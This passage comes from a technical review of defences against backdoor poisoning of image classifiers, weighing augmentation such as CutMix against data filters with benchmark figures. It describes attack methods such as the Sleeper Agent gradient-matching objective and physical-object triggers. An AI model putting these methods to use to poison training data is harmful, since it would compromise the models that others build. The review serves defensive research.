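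Qi and colleagues also found the two filters unreliable against a clean-label attack, but newer filters detected it easily. They tested the clean-label backdoor, which they call CL, and another clean-label attack, SIG, which lays a faint wave pattern over the image. Their dirty-label attacks included BadNet and Trojan, which uses a patch that the attacker designs to activate particular neurons. The filter SCAn looks for two groups within a class, as Activation Clustering does, but uses statistics from trusted clean images. The table gives the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

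| Attack | Labels | Poisoned images | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | wrong | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trojan | wrong | 150 | 18.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CL | correct | 150 | 58.7 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SIG | correct | 1,000 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |

After retraining on the filtered data, the CL attack succeeded 54.2% of the time with Spectral Signatures and 97.9% with Activation Clustering, compared with 99.8% without a defence. With SCAn, SPECTRE and Confusion Training, it succeeded between 0.9% and 1.6% of the time. The 2021 result therefore shows that CutMix beat two early filters on clean-label patches, but not that it beats filtering in general.

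Correct labels only partly explain the early filters' failures. Both filters caught nearly all of the SIG samples, which also have correct labels, though Spectral Signatures discarded 28.6% of the clean images in that test. Spectral Signatures also missed most of the Trojan samples, which have wrong labels. The amount of poison matters too. SIG poisoned a fifth of the target class, while CL poisoned 3% of it.

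Activation Clustering's result on Trojan is doubtful. Qi and colleagues report that it found none of the poison, but that the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7% after filtering. At least one of these figures must be wrong. The filter's two results on CL are consistent with each other.

The clean-label backdoor succeeded 15% of the time after CutMix and about 1% of the time after the newer filters, but these figures come from different laboratories and don't show that the filters work better. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 65% of the time in one laboratory and 99.8% in the other. The filters also used information that CutMix did not need. SCAn and Confusion Training used trusted images, and Qi and colleagues gave SPECTRE the number of poisoned images.

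### Dirty-label attacks

Borgnia and colleagues did not test CutMix against a dirty-label backdoor, where it would probably work less well. When the labels are correct, a network that can no longer rely on the patch can learn what a truck looks like. If the attacker puts the patch on a deer and labels it "truck", nothing about the deer predicts the label. CutMix will sometimes remove the patch and keep part of the "truck" label, but this gives the network no better rule for fitting that label.

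Zhu and colleagues point out a related risk in Attentive CutMix, a variant that pastes the most influential region of one image onto another. In a poisoned image that region may be the trigger, so the method can copy a complete trigger into a clean image. In their experiments with ordinary CutMix, the dirty-label attacks BadNet and Blend had low success rates, but the researchers had already filtered the data.

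Qi and colleagues' benchmark does not include CutMix or mixup. The closest method it includes is decoupled training, whose first stage uses heavy augmentation without labels. This worked well on several dirty-label attacks, reducing the attack success rate to 1.8% for BadNet, 4.4% for Blend and 2.7% for Trojan. On the clean-label attacks, the rate remained at 89.8% for CL and 49.8% for SIG.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about CutMix, probably because of how decoupled training uses labels. After the first stage, it treats images as clean if their labels match their content. This check detects a poisoned deer labelled "truck", but a patched truck labelled "truck" passes and returns to the training set with its label. So a result for one method that relies on augmentation can't be assumed to hold for another.

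### An attack that reverses the ranking

*Sleeper Agent* compares mixup with both early filters on its own clean-label attack, where the filters reduced attack success more than mixup did. The attacker chooses a patch, a source class and a target class, then makes faint changes to 500 CIFAR-10 images of the target class, without putting the patch in any training image.

The attacker calculates the changes from gradients, which give the direction in which training moves the network's parameters. Write $g_{\text{train}}$ for the average gradient on the altered images with their correct labels, and $g_{\text{adv}}$ for the average gradient on patched source images with the target label. The attacker adjusts the altered images to minimise

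$$1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

This is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. When they do, training on the altered images moves the network as if it were learning to assign patched images to the target class. The attacker makes these calculations on a substitute network, retraining it on the poisoned data several times during the process so that the changes still work on a network trained on that data.

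| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 85.3 |
| Mixup | 91.3 | 69.8 |
| Spectral Signatures | 89.9 | 37.2 |
| Activation Clustering | 72.4 | 15.2 |

The uncertainty on the attack success rates is between 5 and 11 points, so the gap between mixup and Spectral Signatures is unlikely to be due to chance. Spectral Signatures left an attack success rate roughly half of mixup's and lost only about 1.4 points more clean accuracy. Activation Clustering had the lowest attack success rate, but it lost almost 20 points of clean accuracy, which few owners would accept.

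Mixup may do badly here because, as with a patch on the whole class, it weakens the alteration and the label together. The attacker also applies augmentation while calculating the changes, so the changes are more likely to survive augmentation during training. The filters may benefit because the attacker picks the images with the largest gradients. The network tends to fit these images poorly, so they may already be unusual members of their class.

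The test does not include CutMix, which worked far better than mixup against patches. But it shows that the ranking in the 2021 comparison depends on the attack, even when every label is correct.

### Later comparisons

A limited search found no experiment from 2024 to 2026 that compared training from scratch with CutMix against SPECTRE, SCAn or Confusion Training on the same poisoned data, though one may exist. The closest found is in *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which compares its own filter, MeCa, with seven other defences.

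MeCa resembles Confusion Training but needs no trusted images. It makes small calculated changes to part of each training image and measures how much a backdoored network's prediction shifts. Predictions for poisoned images tend to change little, so the images with the largest shifts are probably clean. The defender trains the network to get those images wrong while it still learns the rest, and repeats this with a growing set of presumed clean images. Eventually the network recognises little except the trigger. The defender then trains a new network on the images that the old one misclassifies.

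On one dataset with 5% BadNet poison, the comparison gave these results:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| CutMix | 72.3 | 56.0 |
| SCAn, then unlearning | 46.5 | 16.3 |
| MeCa | 73.2 | 0.0 |

This is a poor test of both older methods. The experiment used CutMix only to repair a network that had already learned the backdoor, with ten more passes of training. The network's clean accuracy fell by 22 points, whereas training with CutMix from the start raised clean accuracy in Borgnia and colleagues' experiment. The SCAn version trained the existing network to unlearn the suspected images instead of deleting them and retraining, and the result misclassified more than half of ordinary images. By the paper's standard, this still counts as a successful defence because attack success is below 20%.

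Augmentation also gave mixed results as a repair in *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021). Mixup reduced the success rate of a BadNet attack from 100% to 68.2%, and cutout reduced it to 28.2%. A Trojan attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time after mixup and 50.2% after cutout. The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when the altered images resemble the trigger. The cutout result on BadNet fits this, since cutout blanks a 3×3 square, which resembles a small patch trigger. But neither experiment tests augmentation from the start of training, before the network has learned the trigger.

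*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) combines the two remedies and uses mixup only to regain accuracy. It covers semi-supervised learning, in which the owner has a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one that an attacker may have poisoned. Filtering, together with a second step that hinders the network from learning the trigger, reduced attack success from 90% to 1% but also lowered clean accuracy. To recover it, the defender mixes clean labelled images with unlabelled ones that the network classifies confidently, always giving the clean image the larger share. According to the paper, mixing leaves the trigger pattern intact, so the protection has to come from the earlier steps.

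### What a fair comparison needs

Experiments should test each defence on the same poisoned images, because attacks with the same name vary enormously in strength, as the clean-label backdoor did. They should include both dirty-label and clean-label attacks, since the early filters and decoupled training did well on some attacks and failed on others.

The defences also need equal care in tuning. Clean accuracy after Activation Clustering was 72.4% in *Sleeper Agent* but 90.4% on Qi and colleagues' CL attack, and a different rule for deciding which cluster to delete could account for much of the difference. Qi and colleagues deleted a cluster only if it held less than 35% of its class. They also gave Spectral Signatures the true number of poisoned images, which a real owner would not know. An attacker who adapts to one defence should also adapt to the others. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You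 Robust(er)* (2021) describes how an attacker can adapt to CutMix by preparing the poison using a clean network trained with CutMix.

Every network should train with the same ordinary crops and flips. Borgnia and colleagues specify these for their Witches' Brew experiments but not for the patch test. Yue and colleagues showed how much crops and flips can contribute to a defence. Crops and flips may also help filters, since Qi and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary augmentation widens the separation between poisoned and clean representations. An owner can use both remedies, so the test should include filtering followed by training with CutMix, as well as each remedy alone.

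The methods also differ in computing time. On one graphics card, Spectral Signatures took 77 minutes to filter CIFAR-10 and Confusion Training took 150, and the owner still had to train the final network. CutMix needs only that final training run.

CutMix raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points in the patch test, but it also raises accuracy on unpoisoned datasets, so the gain probably has little to do with the attack. A run on unpoisoned data would show how much of the gain was recovery from the attack, but Borgnia and colleagues give no figures for one.

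Finally, researchers should report accuracy on triggered inputs for every defended network. *Sleeper Agent* reports it only for the undefended network, which classified 13.0% of patched source images correctly, and Borgnia and colleagues do not report it for any network.

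## What wrongly removed clean points and missed poisoned points each cost

Most filters give each training example a suspicion score and delete those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more poison but also deletes more clean data. Augmentation avoids this tradeoff, so a fair comparison of the two remedies depends partly on how much harm each kind of filtering error does.

### Moving the threshold

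An invented example shows how quickly the harm from filtering errors can grow. A dataset has 50,000 images, of which 150 (0.3%) are poisoned. Scores are normally distributed around 0 for clean images and around 3 for poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

| Delete images scoring above | Poisoned images deleted | Poisoned images missed | Clean images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
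| 3 | 75 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 126 | 24 | 1,134 |
| 1 | 147 | 3 | 7,909 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 removes 51 more poisoned images but also 1,067 more clean ones, or about 21 for each poisoned image. Lowering it from 2 to 1 removes only about 20 more poisoned images, along with over 330 clean images for each.

Where to stop depends on how much harm each error does. Let ρ be the poison rate, $f_p(s)$ and $f_c(s)$ the heights of the poisoned and clean curves at score $s$, and $K$ the number of clean images whose loss does as much harm as one missed poisoned image. Lowering the threshold a little further is worthwhile as long as

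$$\frac{f_p(s)}{f_c(s)} > \frac{1-\rho}{\rho K}$$

In the example, 2 is the best threshold if $K$ is about 74, and 1 is the best if $K$ is about 1,490.

A real defender doesn't know the poison rate or the two curves. $K$ also varies, because a missed poisoned image may do no harm if the attack needs many more, or it may be the one that makes the backdoor work. In practice, defenders use cruder rules. For example, Qi and colleagues set STRIP to delete about 10% of the clean images regardless of the attack.

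### Two sets of error rates on one attack

The same benchmark includes real figures for a dataset of this size and poison rate. The Adap-Blend attack is designed to evade filters that look for separate clusters. On CIFAR-10, the attacker adds a faint trigger to 150 images and gives them the target label. The attacker also adds the trigger to about 300 other images but leaves their labels correct. Qi and colleagues do not include these correctly labeled images in the poison rate, and the counts below treat them as clean.

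Confusion Training flags an image if a deliberately confused network still predicts its label. With 2,000 trusted images, it caught 96.2% of the poisoned images in this attack and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. With only 250 trusted images, it caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 21.4%. Both rates were worse, so the smaller trusted set weakened the filter rather than just lowering its threshold. The table converts these rates into numbers of images and adds SCAn, which caught none of the poisoned images.

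| Defence | Poisoned images missed | Clean images deleted | Share of deleted images that were poisoned | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0 | – | 94.0% | 84.8% |
| SCAn | 150 | about 800 | 0% | 93.0% | 81.6% |
| Confusion Training, 2,000 trusted images | 6 | about 1,745 | 8% | 92.8% | 2.2% |
| Confusion Training, 250 trusted images | 11 | about 10,670 | 1.3% | 91.7% | 2.1% |

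Even the better version of Confusion Training deleted about twelve clean images for every poisoned one, because clean images so outnumber poisoned ones.

The weaker version deleted about 8,900 more clean images but lost a surprisingly small 1.1 points of clean accuracy, or 88 more errors on the 8,000 test images. Missing all the poisoned images barely affected clean accuracy but left the attack almost as successful as before.

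The other attacks gave similar results. With 250 trusted images, Confusion Training had a false positive rate above 10% on nine of the eleven attacks. After retraining, clean accuracy was still at least 91.7% and attack success was at most 5.2% in every case. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger datasets could tolerate a high false positive rate, and cite research on dataset pruning, which deletes many training examples without making the model less accurate.

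Whether the lost accuracy is worth the protection depends on how often triggers appear in use. Suppose a share $q$ of all inputs carry the trigger and every error counts equally. Compared with SCAn, the weaker version of Confusion Training adds 1.3 points of error on ordinary inputs and prevents at most 79.5 points on triggered ones. (The true benefit could be smaller, because an input that no longer receives the target label may still receive a wrong one.) The two effects balance when

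$$1.3\,(1-q) = 79.5\,q$$

which gives a $q$ of about 1.6%. If triggers are rarer than that, the model with the backdoor makes fewer errors overall. But an attacker chooses when to use the trigger and will presumably do so when an error is costly. If a triggered error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 0.016%, or one input in 6,000.

### Filtering data that contain no poison

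Every defence that Qi and colleagues ran on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy, but the loss varied by filter. The table shows the percentage of images deleted and the percentage clean accuracy after retraining. The frequency detector is a classifier trained in advance to recognise unusual frequency patterns in images.

| Filter | CIFAR-10: deleted | CIFAR-10: accuracy | GTSRB: deleted | GTSRB: accuracy |
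|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 97.0 |
| Frequency detector | 0.8 | 93.7 | 34.4 | 95.7 |
| Confusion Training | 2.2 | 92.2 | 3.3 | 96.3 |
| SCAn | 2.4 | 92.8 | 2.1 | 96.5 |
| Activation Clustering | 3.5 | 91.6 | 7.1 | 95.3 |
| SPECTRE | 7.5 | 92.0 | 3.1 | 95.9 |
| STRIP | 10.3 | 92.8 | 11.0 | 96.2 |
| Spectral Signatures | 15.0 | 91.3 | 39.1 | 94.8 |

The number of deleted images poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, STRIP deleted about three times as many images as Activation Clustering but lost only half as much accuracy. On the traffic signs, the frequency detector deleted more than a third of the data and lost 1.3 points, while Activation Clustering deleted 7.1% and lost 1.7 points. When Confusion Training's trusted set was cut to 250 images, the share of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 it deleted rose from 2.2% to 12.5%, but accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

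Part of the measured loss may have a cause other than the deletion of clean images. In five of the CIFAR-10 attacks, SCAn's false positive rate rounded to zero at one decimal place, yet clean accuracy after retraining was 0.3 to 0.9 points lower than without a defense. One of the five was SIG, a clean-label attack, where removing the poison also removes a fifth of the target class and so might well reduce accuracy. In the other four, the poisoned images were mislabeled, so deleting them should not have lowered accuracy. The cause might be a difference in how the final networks were trained. Losses of about half a point in the table are therefore weak evidence that filtering does harm.

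A filter can avoid most of this harm by first testing whether the dataset contains an attack. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes such a filter for triggers that make small changes to pixel values. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and, for each pair of classes, searches for a small pattern that makes the network classify images of one class as the other. If the pattern needed to move images into one class is much smaller than for the rest, that class is probably the attacker's target. The defender then subtracts that pattern from each image labelled as the target class and deletes the image if the network's prediction changes.

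If no pattern is unusually small, the defender deletes nothing. Xiang and colleagues trained twelve networks on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and the test falsely flagged one. In their main experiment, the test detected the attack in all 36 combinations of attack and network, and it needed no trusted images. The method relies on the trigger being a small addition to the image, so it may not work for other kinds of trigger, such as an object in the scene.

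### Which images the filter deletes

When a filter deletes mostly from one class, the false positive rate over the whole dataset understates the loss of clean images from that class. Xiang and colleagues count false positives only among the clean images of the target class. In one of their CIFAR-10 attacks on a narrow version of ResNet-18, Activation Clustering deleted 45.0% of that class's clean images and caught only 30.6% of the poison. The dataset-wide false positive rate would be about 4.5%.

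The choice of network made a large difference. On the same attack, Activation Clustering caught 88.4% of the poison with no false positives when the defender used a wider version of ResNet-18. Spectral Signatures also did badly on the narrow network. In another attack, it deleted 16.9% of the poisoned images and 18.3% of the clean ones in the target class, slightly worse than choosing images at random. Xiang and colleagues had specified which class both filters should search.

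Confusion Training removes images only from classes it identifies as likely targets, so its deletions are also concentrated. If it flagged only the true target class in the Adap-Blend test, the 1,745 deleted clean images were about 35% of that class. The version with 250 trusted images deleted more images than two classes contain, so it must have flagged at least three classes in at least one of its runs.

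Deletions may do more damage per image when they are concentrated in fewer classes. Qi and colleagues' implementations of Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE allow a rough test. Apart from differences in class size, both delete the same number of images from each class they touch. Spectral Signatures deletes from all ten CIFAR-10 classes and SPECTRE from only the five most suspicious, so SPECTRE deletes about half as many images in total. The last three columns give clean accuracy in per cent.

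| Attack | Deleted from each affected class | No defence | Spectral Signatures, ten classes | SPECTRE, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 images | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| SIG | 1,500 images | 93.8 | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| WaNet | half the class | 93.0 | 87.4 | 87.4 |

In the WaNet test, clean accuracy fell to the same level with both filters, although SPECTRE deleted half as many images. One likely reason is that SPECTRE left five classes twice as large as the other five, and a network trained on uneven classes tends to favour the larger ones. The two filters also chose different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of uneven class sizes.

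Within a class, the clean images that Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering delete may be mostly unusual ones. Spectral Signatures deletes images that lie far from the class average, and Activation Clustering deletes the smaller of two clusters, so either may delete an uncommon kind of ship that has no trigger. STRIP deletes images whose prediction stays stable under blending, and the clean ones among them are probably the easiest. The training set has many easy images, which may be why STRIP's deletions reduce accuracy so little.

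Unusual images are also harder to replace. If the training set contains 3,000 similar photographs of container ships, losing 1,000 of them may hardly matter. If it contains 40 photographs of submarines and the filter deletes 30, the network has to learn what a submarine looks like from the remaining ten.

The damage would barely show in overall accuracy. If submarines make up 2% of the ships in a test set with ten equal classes, they are 0.2% of all test images. Going from classifying every submarine correctly to classifying none would lower clean accuracy by 0.2 points, which is no larger than the typical variation between Qi and colleagues' repeated runs.

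Confusion Training with a small trusted set could have the same problem, because it can confuse the network only about the kinds of image in that set. With 250 trusted images, 25 in each of ten classes, a kind of image that makes up 2% of its class has a 60% chance of being absent. With 2,000 trusted images, the chance is under 2%. If the trusted set has no submarines, the confused network may still label them "ship" correctly, and the filter will then delete them as poison.

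This argument about rare images is an inference from how the filters work, and Qi and colleagues report only overall accuracy. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem with training methods designed to withstand manipulated data, which make a model less sensitive to small groups of examples. They cite earlier work showing that this can harm accuracy and fairness. An owner who filters images of people should therefore check accuracy for each group separately, and compare the removed images with the rest before discarding them.

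### How much missed poison is too much

The share of poison a filter catches does not determine whether the attack still works. On Blend, SCAn caught 93.1% of the poisoned images and left an attack success rate of 7.1%. The frequency detector caught 90.7%, only about four fewer images, but left a success rate of 33.7%. The table gives more examples from Qi and colleagues' experiments, with true positive rates converted into numbers of missed images.

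| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Filter | Missed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 150 | SCAn | 10 | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 150 | Spectral Signatures | 12 | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 150 | Frequency detector | 14 | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 2,500 | SCAn | 308 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 150 | SPECTRE | 33 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 150 | Frequency detector | 52 | 98.5% |
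| GTSRB, Blend | 392 | SPECTRE | 5 | 14.6% |
| GTSRB, Blend | 392 | Activation Clustering | 17 | 71.8% |
| GTSRB, Blend | 392 | SCAn | 18 | 37.0% |

The number of poisoned images an attack needs explains some of these differences. WaNet warps each image differently, which is hard for a network to learn from a few examples. Qi and colleagues found that it did not work reliably below a poison rate of 2%, or 1,000 images, so the 308 that SCAn missed were too few. Blend adds the same faint picture to every poisoned image, and on the traffic signs five missed images still left an attack success rate of 14.6%.

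The number of poisoned images a filter misses does not fully explain how well the attack works afterward. On the traffic signs, Activation Clustering and SCAn missed almost the same number of Blend images, but the attack was about twice as successful after Activation Clustering. The two filters may have missed different images, some more useful to the attacker than others. Similarly, Xiang and colleagues' filter missed 85 of 500 images with a four-pixel trigger and left an attack success rate of 3.5%, but when it missed only 26 of 500 images with a faint chessboard pattern, the rate was 4.9%.

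The Adap-Patch results suggest that a filter can even help the attacker. Like Adap-Blend, this attack includes triggered images with correct labels, about 150 here. These images make the poison harder to detect, but they also give the network examples of the trigger with other labels. If a filter removes most of the poison but leaves these images, they counteract the backdoor.

SPECTRE looks for outliers in the most suspicious classes, so it probably left many of the correctly labelled images alone. The frequency detector responds to a trigger whatever the image's label, so it probably deleted many of them along with the poison. Its false positive rate was 1.2% on this attack and 0.7% or 0.8% on most others, which fits this explanation. It also missed 19 more poisoned images than SPECTRE. The experiment does not show which difference mattered more.

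Activation Clustering caught poisoned points unevenly in the CIFAR-10 Blend attack, so the attack's success against the retrained models also varied widely. It averaged 31.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 41.3 points, which would fit two runs at about 7% and one at about 79%.

### When the defender knows only part of the poison

Sometimes a developer learns about an attack after training, perhaps through a tip-off or by inspecting a random sample of the data. They can then list some of the poisoned images but know that others remain. Goel and colleagues studied how much of the poison a developer must identify before removing it helps.

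The attack turned a few pixels white in the bottom-right corner of an image and changed its label. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set, or 500 images, was poisoned, and the defender received a random share α of those images, from 10% to 100%. The main measure was accuracy on triggered inputs.

Deleting the known poisoned images and retraining from scratch worked well when the defender knew every poisoned image. When the defender knew less than 80% of them, it brought no improvement, because the more than 100 that remained were enough to maintain the backdoor. Goel and colleagues found similar trends at poison rates of 0.2% and 2%.

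They also tested methods for "unlearning", which alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers developed most of these methods to handle people's requests to delete their data. In that setting, the developer knows exactly which examples to remove, and retraining without them is the ideal result. When only some of the poisoned points have been identified, retraining without them is no longer ideal because the remaining data still contain poison. Most unlearning methods try to imitate retraining with less computation, so they failed in the same way.

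The exception was Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the network parameters that affect the error much more on the known poison than on the rest of the data. This restored accuracy on triggered inputs even when the defender knew only 10% of the poison, or 50 images. It took under two minutes, compared with about 50 minutes for retraining.

The method probably works because a simple trigger depends on a few parameters. Goel and colleagues found some parameters that were about 800 times as important for the known poison as for the other data. When they mixed up the labels of two classes without a trigger, no parameter reached a ratio of 200, and the method failed completely.

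Selective Synaptic Dampening lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.9 points from 90.5% on CIFAR-10, and by 3.3 points from 73.8% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 loss was larger than the 5.6 points that Qi and colleagues measured when Spectral Signatures deleted nearly half of the clean data, although the networks and attacks differ. The method was also very sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each result and chose the one that best balanced accuracy on a validation set against the share of known poisoned images whose predicted label changed.

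Their results seem to conflict with Anti-Backdoor Learning, in which training against at most 500 poisoned images weakened a backdoor that 4,500 others supported. Scrub, one of the unlearning methods they tested, also trains against the known poison, but it did poorly until the defender knew most of it. Timing may explain the difference. Scrub trains against the known images only in the first 200 of its 1,000 steps, then trains on data that still contain poison, while Anti-Backdoor Learning keeps training against the isolated images until the end.

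On a medical dataset with only two classes, Scrub improved accuracy considerably even when the defender knew fewer of the poisoned points. With two classes, moving the network away from an image's wrong label moves it towards the right one.

These experiments give the defender a cleaner list than a filter would. Every image on Goel and colleagues' list is poisoned, and they leave lists that include clean images to future work. In the Adap-Blend example, only 8% of the images that Confusion Training flagged were poisoned. With a list like that, a method that shrinks the parameters most important to the flagged images might reduce the network's accuracy on clean images. Goel and colleagues also choose the listed images at random, while a filter catches the poisoned images that are easiest to detect, which may not represent the ones it misses.

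Later papers also study this problem. *Potion* (2024) focuses on removing poison from a trained model and reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening has limited success and severely damages the model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also treats retraining as an inadequate standard when some of the poison is unknown, and notes that removing the poison becomes harder as the identified share falls.

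Another approach is to make the list longer. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from at least one test input that the attack has affected, such as a misclassified image that a user reports. It uses influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a particular prediction, to trace the error back to the poisoned images. The defender then deletes those images and retrains. The paper reports better results than five detection methods in every setting tested. But an owner who filters before the first training run can't use this method, because they have no affected test input to start from.

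Goel and colleagues warn that finding the rest of the poison from a small sample of it may sometimes be impossible. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a few dozen examples may be too few to identify a subtle pattern among those numbers.

### Choosing between a strict and a lenient threshold

A strict threshold deletes every image that looks at all suspicious, and a lenient one deletes only the most suspicious. A strict threshold makes sense when a successful attack would do serious harm and each class has many similar images. The CIFAR-10 results support this, since Confusion Training could delete a fifth of the clean data and end up only about two points less accurate than no defence.

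A lenient threshold is better when the data are probably clean or the classes are small. The traffic-sign set has about 900 training images per class on average, so deleting a number of images that CIFAR-10 could lose without much harm might remove most of a class. Leniency also suits defences that use suspected images for further training, such as Anti-Backdoor Learning, which needs only a small set of images that are very likely to be poisoned. In the invented example, the threshold of 3 catches only half of the poison, but more than half of the images it selects are poisoned, compared with fewer than 2% at a threshold of 1.

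The owner can also set a strict threshold and have people check the flagged images before deleting them. Confusion Training flagged roughly 1,890 images in the Adap-Blend test. If professional labellers checked these at the error rates Zeng and colleagues measured, deleted clean images would fall from 1,745 to about 160. But the labellers would also return about 16 poisoned images to the dataset, raising the number left from 6 to about 21. That could be enough to restore part of the backdoor, and labellers might miss more when the trigger is faint.

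Augmentation has no threshold, but the owner must still choose how strongly to alter the images. Suppose the owner uses cutout against the 4×4 trigger from the CutMix example, with a box that can land anywhere inside the 32×32 image. The size of the box determines how often it covers the whole trigger and how much of the picture it removes.

| Side of the box | Chance of covering the whole trigger | Share of the image removed |
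|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 4% | 6% |
| 16 pixels | 17% | 25% |
| 24 pixels | 60% | 56% |

A box large enough to hide the trigger most of the time also removes more than half of every image. Four-way mixup had the same trade-off in Borgnia and colleagues' tests. It stopped more attacks than two-way mixup but lowered clean accuracy more.

The damage from augmentation is easier to undo than the damage from filtering. A filter deletes images for the whole of training, while cutout covers a different part of each image every time the network sees it. For example, if cutout covers a submarine's tower in one pass, the tower may be visible in the next. Augmentation may still affect some classes more than others, because an object with one small distinguishing feature loses more when cutout covers it.

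With either remedy, the owner can measure how much a stricter threshold or a larger box lowers clean accuracy, but not how much protection it adds. An owner who chooses the setting with the highest clean accuracy will therefore tend to choose too little protection. In the Adap-Blend test, that owner would choose SCAn over Confusion Training for 0.2 points more clean accuracy, and the attack would still work more than 80% of the time.

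## Which triggers and which attackers defeat each defence

Some triggers will get through however well the owner sets the threshold or the size of the box. Augmentation works only if its random changes damage the trigger more than the object in the picture, while filtering works only if the network represents poisoned samples differently from clean ones. An attacker who knows which defence the owner uses can try to break the condition that defence relies on.

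### Triggers that survive augmentation

CutMix works well against small patches, but a faint picture blended over the whole image is harder to remove, because CutMix reduces the picture's area and the label's weight by the same proportion. Warps and rotations should also survive, because the part of the image that CutMix keeps is still warped or rotated.

An owner could defeat a rotation trigger by randomly rotating all the training images, since rotated images would then appear under every label. But the owner would have to guess what kind of trigger the attacker chose.

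Everyday objects used as triggers are also difficult to defend against. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without objects such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They trained three face-recognition networks on images augmented with random flips, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the image. At a poison rate of 25%, six of the seven objects worked as triggers more than 90% of the time on all three networks, except that white tape worked 81% of the time on one of them.

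The seventh object, a pair of earrings, worked as a trigger only 58% to 85% of the time. Editing the images to move the earrings onto the face raised the success rate on one network from 69% to 99%. The networks relied mostly on the middle of the face, so a trigger there had more influence.

CutMix may also be less effective against physical triggers such as sunglasses, because a box that hides the sunglasses usually hides the eyes too, leaving the network less of the face to learn from instead. A limited search found no test of CutMix or mixup on physical triggers.

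Altering the images at test time did not reliably help either. When Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added noise, sunglasses and bandanas still worked well as triggers, even under some changes that noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Triggers that survive filtering

Wenger and colleagues also tested two filters against the physical-object triggers. Spectral Signatures caught 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, and retraining without the flagged photographs lowered attack success by less than two percentage points. Activation Clustering caught 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs but flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones, so it flagged clean photographs at a higher rate.

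The researchers attribute this to real objects activating many of the same neurons as ordinary faces. The high poison rate probably contributed as well. With ten people and a quarter of the training set poisoned, each person's clean photographs made up about 7.5% of the data, so the target person's class was about 77% poison. Both filters are designed for classes in which poison is the minority, and a filter that flags the smaller group for removal would delete the clean photographs.

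The attack also worked in a setting that would test the filters more fairly, where the volunteers were only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and the target was one of the other 65. It succeeded at least 85% of the time with five of the six objects. Wenger and colleagues do not report filter results for that setting.

A low poison rate makes filtering harder, but it is not always enough to evade a good filter. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested the Blend attack on CIFAR-10 with only 50 poisoned images. Without a defence, the attack still succeeded 69.7% of the time. SPECTRE caught 84% of the poisoned images, and attack success fell to 8.7% after retraining.

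The table lists the evidence for each remedy against each kind of trigger. It combines these results with those of Borgnia and colleagues, Struppek and colleagues, *Sleeper Agent* and the benchmark in which Qi and colleagues introduced Confusion Training. It covers only augmentation applied throughout training and leaves out methods that combine the remedies. "No test found" means only that the same limited search found no test.

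| Trigger | Augmentation | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, correct labels | CutMix cut attack success from 45.6% to 7.0% | Early filters unreliable; SPECTRE and Confusion Training caught all the poison in a similar attack |
| Small patch, wrong labels | CutMix: no test found | Both early and newer filters caught all BadNet samples on CIFAR-10 |
| Faint pattern over the image | Ordinary augmentation left attack success at 68% to 94%; CutMix: no test found | SPECTRE and Confusion Training caught all Blend samples on CIFAR-10 |
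| Slight warp | CutMix: no test found | Confusion Training caught at least 96.5%; SPECTRE caught 88.7% on CIFAR-10 and none on traffic signs |
| Rotation | No test found | Confusion Training caught 83.6% |
| Patch absent from the training images | CutMix cut success from 60% to 10% in one attack; mixup cut it from 85% to 70% in another | Early filters failed in the first attack and helped in the second; newer filters: no test found |
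| Everyday object | Flips, shifts and small rotations did not stop it; CutMix: no test found | Early filters missed about half; newer filters: no test found |
| Trigger also on correctly labelled images of other classes | CutMix: no test found | Confusion Training caught at least 94%; other filters varied widely |

CutMix has mostly worked well in tests, but researchers have tested it against few kinds of trigger. They have tested filters against many more, so more of the filters' failures are known.

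### Attackers who adapt to a filter

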